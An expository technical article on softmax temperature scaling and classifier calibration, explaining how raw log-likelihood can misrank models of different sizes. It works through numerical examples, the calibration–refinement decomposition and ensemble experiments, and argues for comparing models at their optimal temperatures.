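# Temperature scaling and the comparison of log-likelihoods across models of different sizes

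## Log-likelihood, softmax temperature and calibration

A neural network classifier outputs a probability for each class. The standard measure of those probabilities is the log-likelihood, which depends on how much probability the network gave to the correct answers. A larger network can choose the right class more often than a smaller one and still have a worse log-likelihood. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) described how the probabilities from networks of that time got worse even as classification errors became fewer.

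### Logits, softmax and negative log-likelihood

The last layer of a classifier produces one unnormalised score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁, …, z_K, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The softmax outputs are all positive and sum to 1. They depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The class with the largest logit has the largest probability. That class is the model's prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

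Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes, and for one photograph its logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox. The classifier predicts cat, with confidence 0.665.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of this one prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true label. If the animal is a cat, that is −ln 0.665 = 0.41. If it is a dog the NLL is 1.41, and if it is a fox, 2.41. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. For a data set of n inputs x₁, …, x_n with true labels y₁, …, y_n, the NLL of the model is the average

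NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

and lower is better. Cross-entropy loss and log loss are other names for the same quantity.

The loss on a single example depends only on the probability the model assigns to the true class, not on how it divides the rest among the wrong classes. The loss also has no upper bound. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Classifier Calibration* that a few examples in which the true class had a very low probability can dominate the average, and that a single probability of zero makes it infinite.

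This is enough to reproduce the puzzle with invented numbers. On a two-class task, a large network is right 80% of the time and always has confidence 0.99. A small network is right 70% of the time and always has confidence 0.70. The large network's NLL is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.61 = 0.93, almost all of it from the errors, each of which has a loss of 4.61 nats. The small network's NLL is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61, so the large network has a clearly worse NLL despite its higher accuracy.

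A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next in a text. Papers on language models usually report the NLL as perplexity, which is its exponential. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model has at each step. Perplexity is 1 if the model always gives the true token probability 1, infinite if it always gives it probability 0, and equal to the size of the vocabulary if it spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. For the photograph of a cat above, the perplexity is 1/0.665, or about 1.5. An even guess among three animals has an NLL of ln 3 = 1.10 and a perplexity of 3.

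### Softmax temperature

The softmax temperature T is a positive number that divides every logit before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

At T = 1 the probabilities are those of the model as trained, and the NLL is the raw NLL. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) made this formula widely known in machine learning with *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They raised T to get softer probabilities from a large network and then trained a small network to match them. Many papers instead use the inverse temperature β = 1/T, which multiplies the logits. The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system at a given temperature is in a given state, with the state's energy in place of the negative logit.

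For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, three temperatures give these values:

| T | Cat | Dog | Fox | NLL if cat | NLL if dog | NLL if fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 4.14 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 1.68 |

Cat has the highest probability in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The prediction and accuracy are therefore the same at any temperature. The NLL does change, and whether it rises or falls depends on the true label. Lowering T to 0.5 reduces the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 when the true label is cat, but raises it from 2.41 to 4.14 when the true label is fox.

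The best temperature for a whole data set depends on how often the model is right. Take ten photographs that all receive these logits. If nine show cats and one shows a dog, the average NLL is 0.34 at T = 0.5, 0.51 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2, so T = 0.5 is the best of the three. If five show cats, three show dogs and two show foxes, the averages at the same temperatures are 1.54, 1.11 and 1.03, so T = 2 is the best. A model's optimal temperature is the one that gives the lowest NLL on the data of interest. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from labelled examples.

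In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show how temperature affects the uncertainty of any single prediction. They measure uncertainty by the entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is the model's average NLL if its own probabilities are the true ones. The derivative of the entropy with respect to β is −β times the variance of the logits under the model's probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so entropy never falls as T rises. In the table it rises from 0.44 to 0.83 to 1.02 nats, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. As T grows without limit, the probabilities become equal, and as T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top class unless there is a tie for first place.

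The formula implies that a temperature can be applied without the logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power β and rescaling the results to sum to 1 is exactly equivalent to applying the temperature to the logits. This works because the logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a constant, which cancels in the rescaling. So anyone with a model's full list of probabilities can compute its NLL at any temperature without running the network again.

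Chatbot users know temperature as a setting they adjust by hand to control how varied the generated text is. Measuring or correcting a classifier's probabilities uses the same formula that chatbots apply to each token, but with T fitted to labelled data.

### Full calibration and top-class calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which they forecast an 80% chance of rain. Silva Filho and colleagues quote the UK Met Office's explanation that one dry day does not make such a forecast wrong, since 80% is not certainty. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether the probabilities match the frequencies. The same holds for classifiers. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions with confidence 0.7, which are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right.

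With more than two classes there are several ways to make this precise, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. Full calibration concerns the whole list of probabilities. Write p(X) for the list that the model outputs on a random input X with true label Y. The model is fully calibrated if, for every list q = (q₁, …, q_K) that it can output and every class k,

P(Y = k | p(X) = q) = q_k

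Of all the photographs for which the model outputs 70% cat, 10% dog and 20% fox, 70% must show cats, 10% dogs and 20% foxes. Other names for this condition are multiclass, joint, canonical and strong calibration.

Top-class calibration asks only that the confidence be right. If Ŷ is the predicted class, then for every confidence level c,

P(Y = Ŷ | confidence = c) = c

Top-class calibration, which most papers call confidence calibration, is much weaker than calibration across all classes. Suppose a model outputs 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox on each of 100 photographs, of which 60 show cats, 10 show dogs and 30 show foxes. Its confidence of 0.6 matches its accuracy of 60%, so its top-class calibration is perfect, but it overstates the probability of dog and understates the probability of fox by 0.2 each.

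The weaker condition is popular because it can be tested on data. Confidence is a single number, whereas a full list of probabilities over K classes has K − 1 free numbers, so few inputs will share nearly the same list. According to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), full calibration is already infeasible to achieve or verify with four or five classes. That paper also uses "top-label calibration" in a stricter sense, which requires the confidence to be right for each predicted class separately. Lane uses the same phrase to mean ordinary confidence calibration, so readers have to check the definition each time.

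A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) note in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that any model that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is calibrated. A second forecaster who announces 80% on half the days and 20% on the other half is also calibrated if it rains on 80% and 20% of those days respectively. The first forecaster has an NLL of 0.69 and the second has an NLL of 0.50. The difference measures how much more the second forecaster knows about individual days.

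A classifier is overconfident when its confidence tends to exceed its accuracy, and underconfident in the opposite case. Mattei and Loureiro trace the link between calibration and temperature to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 tested the calibration of two-outcome forecasts by fitting β to their probabilities. He expected a calibrated forecaster to have a β of 1. A β between 0 and 1 meant that the "probabilities vary too much", in his words. This is overconfidence, and a temperature above 1 corrects it.

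### Proper scoring rules, the Brier score and ECE

A scoring rule S(p, y) assigns a penalty to a forecast p once the outcome y is known. If the true probabilities are q, the expected penalty is S(p, q) = Σ_k q_k S(p, k). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the rule as proper if

S(q, q) ≤ S(p, q) for all p and q

and as strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q. Under a strictly proper rule a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty has to report exactly what he or she believes. Some authors reverse the sign and treat the score as a reward, so that higher is better.

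NLL is strictly proper, which may seem odd for a loss that looks only at the true class. The property belongs to the average. If the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the expected NLL is −(0.8 ln p₁ + 0.2 ln p₂), and the only forecast that minimises it is 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The other proper rule in common use is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome,

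Brier = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)²

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Averaged over a data set it lies between 0 and 2, although many authors halve it.

The Brier score and NLL both split exactly into a penalty for bad calibration and a penalty for lack of information, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) calls calibration error and refinement error. But the two rules weigh mistakes differently. The large network from the earlier example, with accuracy 80% and confidence 0.99, has a Brier score of 0.39, while the small one, with accuracy 70% and confidence 0.70, has 0.42. The large network therefore does better than the small one on the Brier score but worse on NLL. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can disagree in this way about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data.

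The expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration alone, and it usually refers to top-class calibration. Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting the n predictions by confidence into M bins of equal width, B₁, …, B_M. In each bin, acc(B_m) is the share of predictions that are right, conf(B_m) is the average confidence and |B_m| is the number of predictions. Then

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

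All the large network's predictions fall into one bin, with accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.99, so its ECE is 0.19. The small network's ECE is zero. Unlike NLL and the Brier score, ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

### Training, held-out and test data

Researchers divide their labelled examples into three sets before computing any of these figures. They fit the network's weights on the training set, usually by minimising the NLL. The held-out set, or validation set, is for later choices such as the temperature, because a network's confidence on examples it was fitted to is a poor guide to its confidence on new ones. The test set is for the final measurement only, since choosing the temperature on the test labels would make the NLL look better than it would be on fresh data. Guo and colleagues assume that all three sets come from the same distribution.

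## How a loss splits into calibration error and refinement error

Suppose that two networks, one large and one small, sort photographs into cats and dogs. Half of the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and each network is as accurate on cats as on dogs. The large network is right 90% of the time and always has confidence 0.999. The small network is right 80% of the time and always has confidence 0.80. Each right answer from the large network has a loss of −ln 0.999 = 0.001 nats, and each wrong answer has a loss of −ln 0.001 = 6.908. For the small network the two losses are 0.223 and 1.609. The raw NLLs are therefore

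large: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 6.908 = 0.692

small: 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500

By this measure, the large network is much worse than the small one. It is barely better than a forecast of 50% for every photograph, which has an NLL of ln 2 = 0.693.

With two classes, a confidence of c corresponds to a gap of ln(c / (1 − c)) between the two logits. The large network's gap is ln 999 = 6.907. A confidence of 0.90, which would match its accuracy, corresponds to a gap of ln 9 = 2.197. Dividing the logits by T = 6.907 / 2.197 = 3.14 therefore gives a confidence of 0.90, and the NLL becomes

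large at T = 3.14: 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

No other temperature gives a lower NLL, since −0.9 ln c − 0.1 ln(1 − c) is smallest at c = 0.9. The small network's confidence already equals its accuracy, so its optimal temperature is 1 and its NLL stays at 0.500. Temperature scaling has reversed the order of the two networks without changing either one's predicted classes. The large network has a lower NLL than the small one at any temperature between about 1.4 and 11.7, so the temperature does not have to be exact.

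The numbers are extreme, but Berta and colleagues describe how training can push a network in this direction. Once a network separates the classes in its training set almost perfectly, minimising the training loss makes it very confident. That confidence is correct for the training examples but too high for new ones, where the network makes more mistakes. Its ability to tell the classes apart may still be improving.

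### The general formula

The large network's loss was 0.692 nats, of which 0.367 came from overconfidence and 0.325 remained after the correction. Any classifier's loss under any proper scoring rule can be split in a similar way.

For NLL, take all the inputs on which a model outputs the same list of probabilities p₁, …, p_K, and let C_k be the share of them whose true class is k. The average loss in this group is −Σ C_k ln p_k. Adding and subtracting Σ C_k ln C_k gives

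−Σ C_k ln p_k = Σ C_k ln(C_k / p_k) − Σ C_k ln C_k

The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true frequencies C and the forecast p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two lists are equal. The second term is the entropy of the true frequencies, H(C), which doesn't depend on the probabilities that the model attached to the group. Averaging over all groups gives the general result:

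expected NLL = E[KL(C ‖ p)] + E[H(C)] = calibration error + refinement error

Refinement error is zero when the model's output determines the label. It is largest when the output carries no information about the label, and then it equals the entropy of the overall class frequencies.

| Network | NLL | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, T = 1 | 0.692 | 0.367 | 0.325 |
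| Large, T = 3.14 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Small, T = 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The Brier score splits in the same way, with the squared distance Σ (p_k − C_k)² in place of the KL divergence and Σ C_k(1 − C_k) in place of the entropy. The large network's raw Brier score is 0.020 + 0.180 = 0.200 and the small network's is 0 + 0.320 = 0.320, so the large network again does better. Overconfidence makes up more than half of the large network's NLL but only a tenth of its Brier score, because the KL divergence depends on the ratio of true frequency to forecast, which is 100 for the class to which the network gives the lower probability, while the squared distance depends only on their difference, which is 0.099.

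### From Murphy to Bröcker

The decomposition comes from weather forecasting. Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into calibration and refinement in 1963, and ten years later Allan Murphy published a version with three terms. For forecasts of a yes-or-no event such as rain, Murphy's formula is

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. Despite the name, lower reliability is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of rain, ō. Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō). Reliability is the calibration error, and uncertainty minus resolution is the refinement error.

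The three-term version also works for NLL, with the terms in units of information. In the cat and dog example, the uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The large network's output provides 0.368 nats of information about the label, and the small network's provides 0.193 nats.

Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg extended the result in 1982 to every proper score for two-outcome events. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) proved it for any strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. Its derivation is the grouping argument above with a general score in place of the logarithm.

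Bröcker also explained when a raw score can rank two forecasters wrongly. He used DeGroot and Fienberg's notion of sufficiency, under which one forecaster is sufficient for another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts can reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second's. Even then, their scores may fall in either order unless both are calibrated. The two networks are an example. Reversing the large network's answer at random on one photograph in eight lowers its accuracy to 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.80 and makes its answers statistically indistinguishable from the small network's. The large network is therefore sufficient for the small one and has more information, yet its raw NLL is worse. Comparing refinement errors avoids this problem, because Bröcker proved that a sufficient forecaster always has at least as much resolution as the other.

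When neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, Bröcker expected their ranking to depend on the scoring rule, and it can do so even without calibration error. Suppose one two-class model is certain and right on half of its inputs and gives 50% on the rest, while another always has confidence 0.87 and is right 87% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so they differ only in refinement, which is always relative to a particular loss. The first model has the better NLL (0.347 against 0.386) but the worse Brier score (0.250 against 0.226) and the worse accuracy (75% against 87%).

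### Refinement error as the lowest reachable loss

The formula with C is hard to use directly, since a network with many classes seldom outputs the same list twice. A more practical form defines the two terms by what someone could gain from changing the model's outputs. Let g be any rule that replaces each list of probabilities by another list, and write Risk for the expected loss. Berta and colleagues proved in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that for a model f and any proper loss

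refinement error = min over g of Risk(g applied to f)

calibration error = Risk(f) − min over g of Risk(g applied to f)

The proof uses the definition of a proper loss, whose average is lowest when the forecast equals the true frequencies. A rule g depends only on the model's output, so it must assign the same list r to all inputs that share an output. The best r for such a group is therefore C, the true frequencies within the group. The loss that remains is the entropy of C, and averaging it over groups gives the refinement error.

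Meteorologists had already used a similar form. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, showed that Murphy's reliability term equals the Brier score of the issued forecasts minus that of the recalibrated forecasts. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) likewise measures miscalibration as a difference between two mean scores. The theorem of Berta and colleagues adds that, for any number of classes, the expected loss after recalibration is the lowest that any remapping of the forecasts can achieve.

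Several consequences follow from the theorem.

- If no remapping can lower the expected NLL, the model is fully calibrated.
- No remapping can lower refinement error, because a remapping of a remapping is just another remapping of the original output.
- A remapping that keeps different outputs different leaves refinement error unchanged, because someone could undo it. Temperature scaling is of this kind.
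- A remapping that merges different outputs can raise refinement error.

Chidambaram and Ge ran an experiment in which merging greatly increased the NLL. They took a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, with 85.14% accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They set its confidence on every image to its average accuracy on held-out images and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. Accuracy did not change, and ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, the lowest in the comparison and far below the 0.026 that temperature scaling achieved. But the NLL rose from 0.65 to 1.45, whereas temperature scaling reduced it to 0.57. The constant confidence erased the difference between easy and hard images, and the equal division erased the model's ranking of the other classes. Each mistake then had a loss of about 8.8 nats.

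Refinement error can include more than the unavoidable randomness of the task. Suppose that half of the large network's photographs are sharp and it is always right on them, while the other half are blurred and it is right on 80% of them. Its accuracy is still 90%. A network that reported confidence 1 on the sharp photographs and 0.8 on the blurred ones would have an NLL of 0.250 nats. The other 0.075 nats of the large network's refinement error, called grouping loss, arise because it gives both kinds the same confidence. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) concludes that recalibration after training cannot repair such losses and recommends better features or a better model.

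The theorem concerns expected loss. On a finite sample, a minimum over all remappings is useless because, if every example has a slightly different output, some remapping sends each output to the correct label and reaches a loss of zero. Researchers therefore have to restrict g to a small family. Berta and colleagues chose temperature scaling and used the resulting loss to decide when to stop training. They acknowledge that this loss is a biased estimate of refinement error, but they also describe a setting in which a single temperature is enough.

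### A model in which one temperature is enough

The setting has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. An input's feature vector x follows a normal distribution with mean μ in class +1, mean −μ in class −1, and the same covariance matrix Σ in both. The classifier has a weight vector w, computes the logit t = wᵀx, and gives class +1 the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). This is the two-class softmax, with t equal to the logit of class +1 minus the logit of class −1.

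Within each class the logit also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is wᵀμ in class +1 and −wᵀμ in class −1, and its standard deviation in both is

‖w‖_Σ = √(wᵀΣw)

Berta and colleagues call this norm the model's confidence level, because larger weights produce more extreme probabilities. They call a second quantity the expertise level:

a_w = 2wᵀμ / ‖w‖_Σ

The expertise level a_w is the distance between the average logits of the two classes, measured in standard deviations. In the paper it appears as the alignment between w and the weights of the best possible classifier, which is the same number. Doubling every weight doubles the confidence level but does not change the expertise level. The error rate depends only on the expertise level and equals Φ(−a_w/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

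The true odds for a given logit follow from Bayes' rule. The logarithm of the odds of class +1 is

[(t + wᵀμ)² − (t − wᵀμ)²] / (2‖w‖_Σ²) = (a_w / ‖w‖_Σ) × t

whereas the model's own log-odds are simply t. The two agree for every input if the confidence level equals the expertise level. If they differ, dividing the logit by

T = ‖w‖_Σ / a_w

makes them agree everywhere, provided that the model does better than chance. So the optimal temperature is the ratio of confidence to expertise, and it removes the whole calibration error.

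Suppose a network's logits average +6 for class +1 and −6 for the other class, with a standard deviation of 6 in each. Its expertise is 12/6 = 2, and its error rate is 16%. Its confidence level is 6, so the optimal temperature is 6/2 = 3. At a logit of 6, the raw model gives class +1 a probability of 0.998, but the true log-odds are 6/3 = 2, or a probability of 0.88.

In this setting, refinement error and the error rate both depend on the weights only through expertise, and both fall as expertise rises. Calibrated NLL therefore equals refinement error exactly and ranks any two such classifiers in the same order as their accuracy. Raw NLL also depends on the size of the weights, which doesn't affect how well the classifier separates the classes.

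Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, in the limit where the numbers of features and training examples grow together. The penalty that minimised calibration error generally didn't minimise refinement error, and the penalty that minimised raw loss was a compromise between the two. In one case, where the best possible classifier had an error rate of 10%, choosing the penalty by refinement error and then correcting the scale lowered the NLL by 2%. In other settings, the reduction reached 25%.

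The result depends on the symmetry of the set-up. If one class is more common, or the two means are not opposite each other, the true log-odds contain a constant, which changing the temperature cannot add. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* that if the classes also have different covariances, the correct remapping contains the square of the logit, which rescaling cannot reproduce. With more than two classes, matrix scaling is generally needed even when the covariances are equal. It multiplies the list of logits by a full matrix and adds a constant for each class, so it has 110 parameters for ten classes, while temperature scaling has one.

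### What one temperature leaves behind

For classifiers in general, what remains is a pair of inequalities:

raw NLL ≥ calibrated NLL ≥ refinement error

They hold because T = 1 is one of the available temperatures, and every temperature is one of the available remappings. The gap on the right is the miscalibration that the best temperature fails to remove. According to Mattei and Loureiro, fitting a temperature with unlimited data is guaranteed to find the version of the model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence among those that differ only in temperature, though the true distribution may not be among them. At this optimum, the model's actual NLL equals the average entropy of its predictions. Its confidence then matches its loss on average, but can still be too high on some inputs and too low on others.

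Two invented networks on a two-class task show how much this can matter. Network A has confidence 0.90 on half of its inputs, where it is right 98% of the time, and confidence 0.75 on the other half, where it is right 59% of the time. Its logit gaps are ln 9 = 2.197 and ln 3 = 1.099. The slope of the NLL as the inverse temperature changes is the average of each gap multiplied by confidence minus accuracy. At T = 1 this is

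½ × [2.197 × (0.90 − 0.98) + 1.099 × (0.75 − 0.59)] = 0

so A is already at its optimal temperature. Lowering T would help the first half and hurt the second, and raising it would do the reverse. Network B always has confidence 0.95 and is right 85% of the time. It is simply overconfident, and T = 1.70 corrects it completely.

| Network | Raw NLL | Calibrated NLL | Refinement error | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
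| A | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.387 | 0.056 |
| B | 0.493 | 0.423 | 0.423 | 0 |

A has the lower refinement error, so its outputs contain more information about the labels. Raw NLL also ranks A first, but only because B is overconfident. Calibrated NLL ranks B first, since a single temperature can remove all of B's miscalibration and none of A's. In this case, temperature scaling reverses a ranking that was correct by refinement error.

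Such a reversal requires the remainders to differ by more than the refinement errors do. In the cat and dog example, both remainders are zero and the refinement errors differ by 0.175 nats, so the ranking does not reverse. A reversal is more likely when two models have nearly equal calibrated NLLs, or when their miscalibration takes different forms. Researchers can look for a remainder by fitting a remapping with more parameters to both models and checking whether the order changes. The extra parameters can cause overfitting, but Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, found across a large set of benchmarks that well-regularised methods with more parameters often beat temperature scaling, so remainders do occur in practice.

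## The argument for comparing models only at their optimal temperatures

Two models can rank in opposite orders on raw NLL and calibrated NLL, so anyone comparing them has to choose which to use. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) proposed a strict rule: "Comparison of the log-likelihood should only be performed at the optimal temperature." The paper studied ensembles of image classifiers, but its argument applies to any classifier that outputs probabilities.

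### The premises

The argument starts from the claim that the temperature a network learns in training is incidental. Suppose someone copies the large cat and dog network, which is right 90% of the time with confidence 0.999, and doubles every weight and bias in the copy's last layer. This doubles all the logits, so the copy is the original at T = 0.5. It predicts the same class for every photograph and carries the same information about the labels, but its raw NLL is 1.381 instead of 0.692. Both networks have a calibrated NLL of 0.325.

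Training fits this scale to the training examples, and Ashukha and colleagues note that it can be far from optimal for test data. Wrong labels make this worse. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) explains that once a network has learned a mislabelled example, scaling up the last layer lowers the training loss further but raises the loss on similar test inputs, without changing the error rate.

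The next premise is that models differ in how far they are from their optimal temperatures. Ashukha and colleagues found that ensembles tend to be closer to the optimum than single networks, though usually not at it. Ranjan and colleagues found that the optimal temperature of a network trained on noisy labels rose during training. Comparing an ensemble with a single network at T = 1, or a short training run with a long one, therefore partly measures how far each model is from its optimal temperature.

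Ashukha and colleagues warn that comparing models at non-optimal temperatures can produce "an arbitrary ranking" of methods. This is literally true because the NLL of any model that makes at least one mistake grows without limit as T approaches zero, so lowering the better of two such models' temperature far enough will make it look worse. Calibrated NLL does not have this problem, because multiplying all of a model's logits by a constant multiplies its optimal temperature by the same constant and leaves its lowest NLL unchanged.

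The last premise is that a poor temperature is easy to correct. Fitting a temperature means choosing one number using some labelled examples. It requires no retraining and changes no predicted class, whereas correcting poor separation of the classes requires changing the model. Raw NLL includes the loss from both faults, so a model can lose a comparison because of a temperature that its user could have corrected in seconds.

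Ashukha and colleagues therefore treat a model and its fitted temperature as a single system and call that system's score the calibrated log-likelihood. This assumes that whoever uses the model could also fit a temperature, and several of the objections below concern that assumption.

### Evidence from ensembles

The clearest reversal in their experiments involved test-time augmentation. In a plain deep ensemble, every network receives the same central crop of an image. With test-time augmentation, each network receives its own randomly cropped and flipped version, and the ensemble still averages the predictions, so the amount of computation doesn't change. Ashukha and colleagues tried this on ImageNet with ensembles of up to 50 ResNet50 networks.

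At T = 1, augmentation made the ensembles' log-likelihood worse, although it improved their accuracy. After temperature scaling, the larger ensembles did better with augmentation than without it:

| Networks in the ensemble | Calibrated NLL, plain | Calibrated NLL, augmented |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

With 50 networks, the error rate also fell, from 20.63% to 19.39%. With five networks, augmentation was harmful even at the optimal temperature, so using the optimal temperature changes the conclusion only for larger ensembles.

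Ashukha and colleagues traced the poor raw figures to the severe random crops that are standard for ImageNet. Networks that see different fragments of a picture disagree more, and averaging their predictions presumably makes the ensemble underconfident. Milder crops fixed the calibration, but severe crops could give much better results after the ensemble's temperature was fitted. Choosing the crop strength by raw NLL could therefore produce a worse system.

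Temperature scaling also narrowed the gap between ordinary and Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and its prediction is an average over samples from that distribution. Ashukha and colleagues tested several approximate methods, including variational inference, the K-FAC Laplace approximation and dropout. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, much of the advantage of these three disappeared at the optimal temperature. For the ResNet164 architecture, for example, the calibrated NLL was 0.144 for a single ordinary network and 0.146 for both variational inference and K-FAC Laplace with ten samples.

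A gap remained in some settings. With the older VGG16 architecture on CIFAR-10, variational inference still had a calibrated NLL of 0.184, against 0.223 for the single network. On CIFAR-100, the figures for a WideResNet were 0.727 and 0.797. Temperature therefore explains part of the Bayesian advantage in these experiments, and the rest is a real difference in how informative the predictions are about the labels. Deep ensembles also moved into first place on CIFAR-100 after calibration, for both WideResNet and VGG16.

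Across the ensembles, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy was above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after. One would expect this increase if temperature had been adding noise to the raw log-likelihoods, since accuracy doesn't depend on temperature. The increase is weaker evidence than the reversals, because agreeing with accuracy doesn't by itself make a measure of probabilities better.

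### Why the Brier score has the same weakness

The Brier score might seem to be a way out, since overconfidence does less damage to it than to NLL. For a two-class model with accuracy a and constant confidence c, and equal accuracy on both classes,

Brier = 2a(1 − a) + 2(c − a)²

Temperature scaling removes the term 2(c − a)² from the Brier score, where c is confidence and a is accuracy, and leaves 2a(1 − a) unchanged. If a large network is right 75% of the time with confidence 0.999 and a small one is right 70% of the time with confidence 0.70, their raw Brier scores are 0.499 and 0.420. At its optimal temperature of 6.3, the large network scores 0.375, which is better than the small one's 0.420. The raw Brier scores therefore put the two networks in the wrong order, as do the raw NLLs (1.73 against 0.61).

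Overconfidence could never add more than 0.125 to the Brier score here, whereas it can add any amount to NLL. Ashukha and colleagues found that the two scores had a strong linear correlation across their models and changed similarly with temperature.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, give a useful way to see why both scores depend on temperature and accuracy does not. Suppose that a user of a two-class model acts on class 1 whenever its probability q is at least some threshold t. Missing class 1 costs 1/t, and a false alarm costs 1/(1 − t), which makes t the best threshold for a user who trusts the probabilities. If the true class is 1, the user pays only when t is above q, and the total cost over all possible thresholds is

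∫ from q to 1 of (1/t) dt = −ln q

which is the NLL. Weighting the thresholds by t(1 − t) instead of equally gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, so extreme thresholds count for less. Accuracy uses only the threshold 0.5. Changing the temperature never moves a probability across 0.5, but it does move probabilities across other thresholds. When the large cat and dog network's confidence drops from 0.999 to 0.90, every user with a threshold between those values makes a different decision.

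### Choosing when to stop training

The same problem arises within a single training run. Researchers often save a network after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the version with the lowest loss on validation data. The optimal temperatures of the saved versions can differ a great deal.

Berta and colleagues tested whether it is better to choose the epoch by validation loss after temperature scaling. They trained two image classifiers, a ResNet-18 and a larger WideResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with 10% of the training data held out for validation, and they repeated it ten times. Every chosen network then received a fitted temperature, so any difference in the final test loss came from the choice of epoch. The table gives the average test NLL after temperature scaling for three ways of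 choosing:

| Network and data | Chosen by raw NLL | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by NLL after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

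The gain over raw NLL was about 3% on CIFAR-100, 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and close to zero on SVHN. The CIFAR-100 differences are well outside the 95% confidence intervals, which are at most ±0.008. For the ResNet-18, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 but did not improve on CIFAR-100, where the whole gain came from better probabilities. Choosing by the raw Brier score worked nearly as well on CIFAR-10 but gave no real improvement over raw NLL on CIFAR-100.

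The method is guaranteed to give some improvement on the validation set because it directly minimises the quantity that matters after temperature scaling. In the experiments, the improvement carries over to new data but is modest for these networks.

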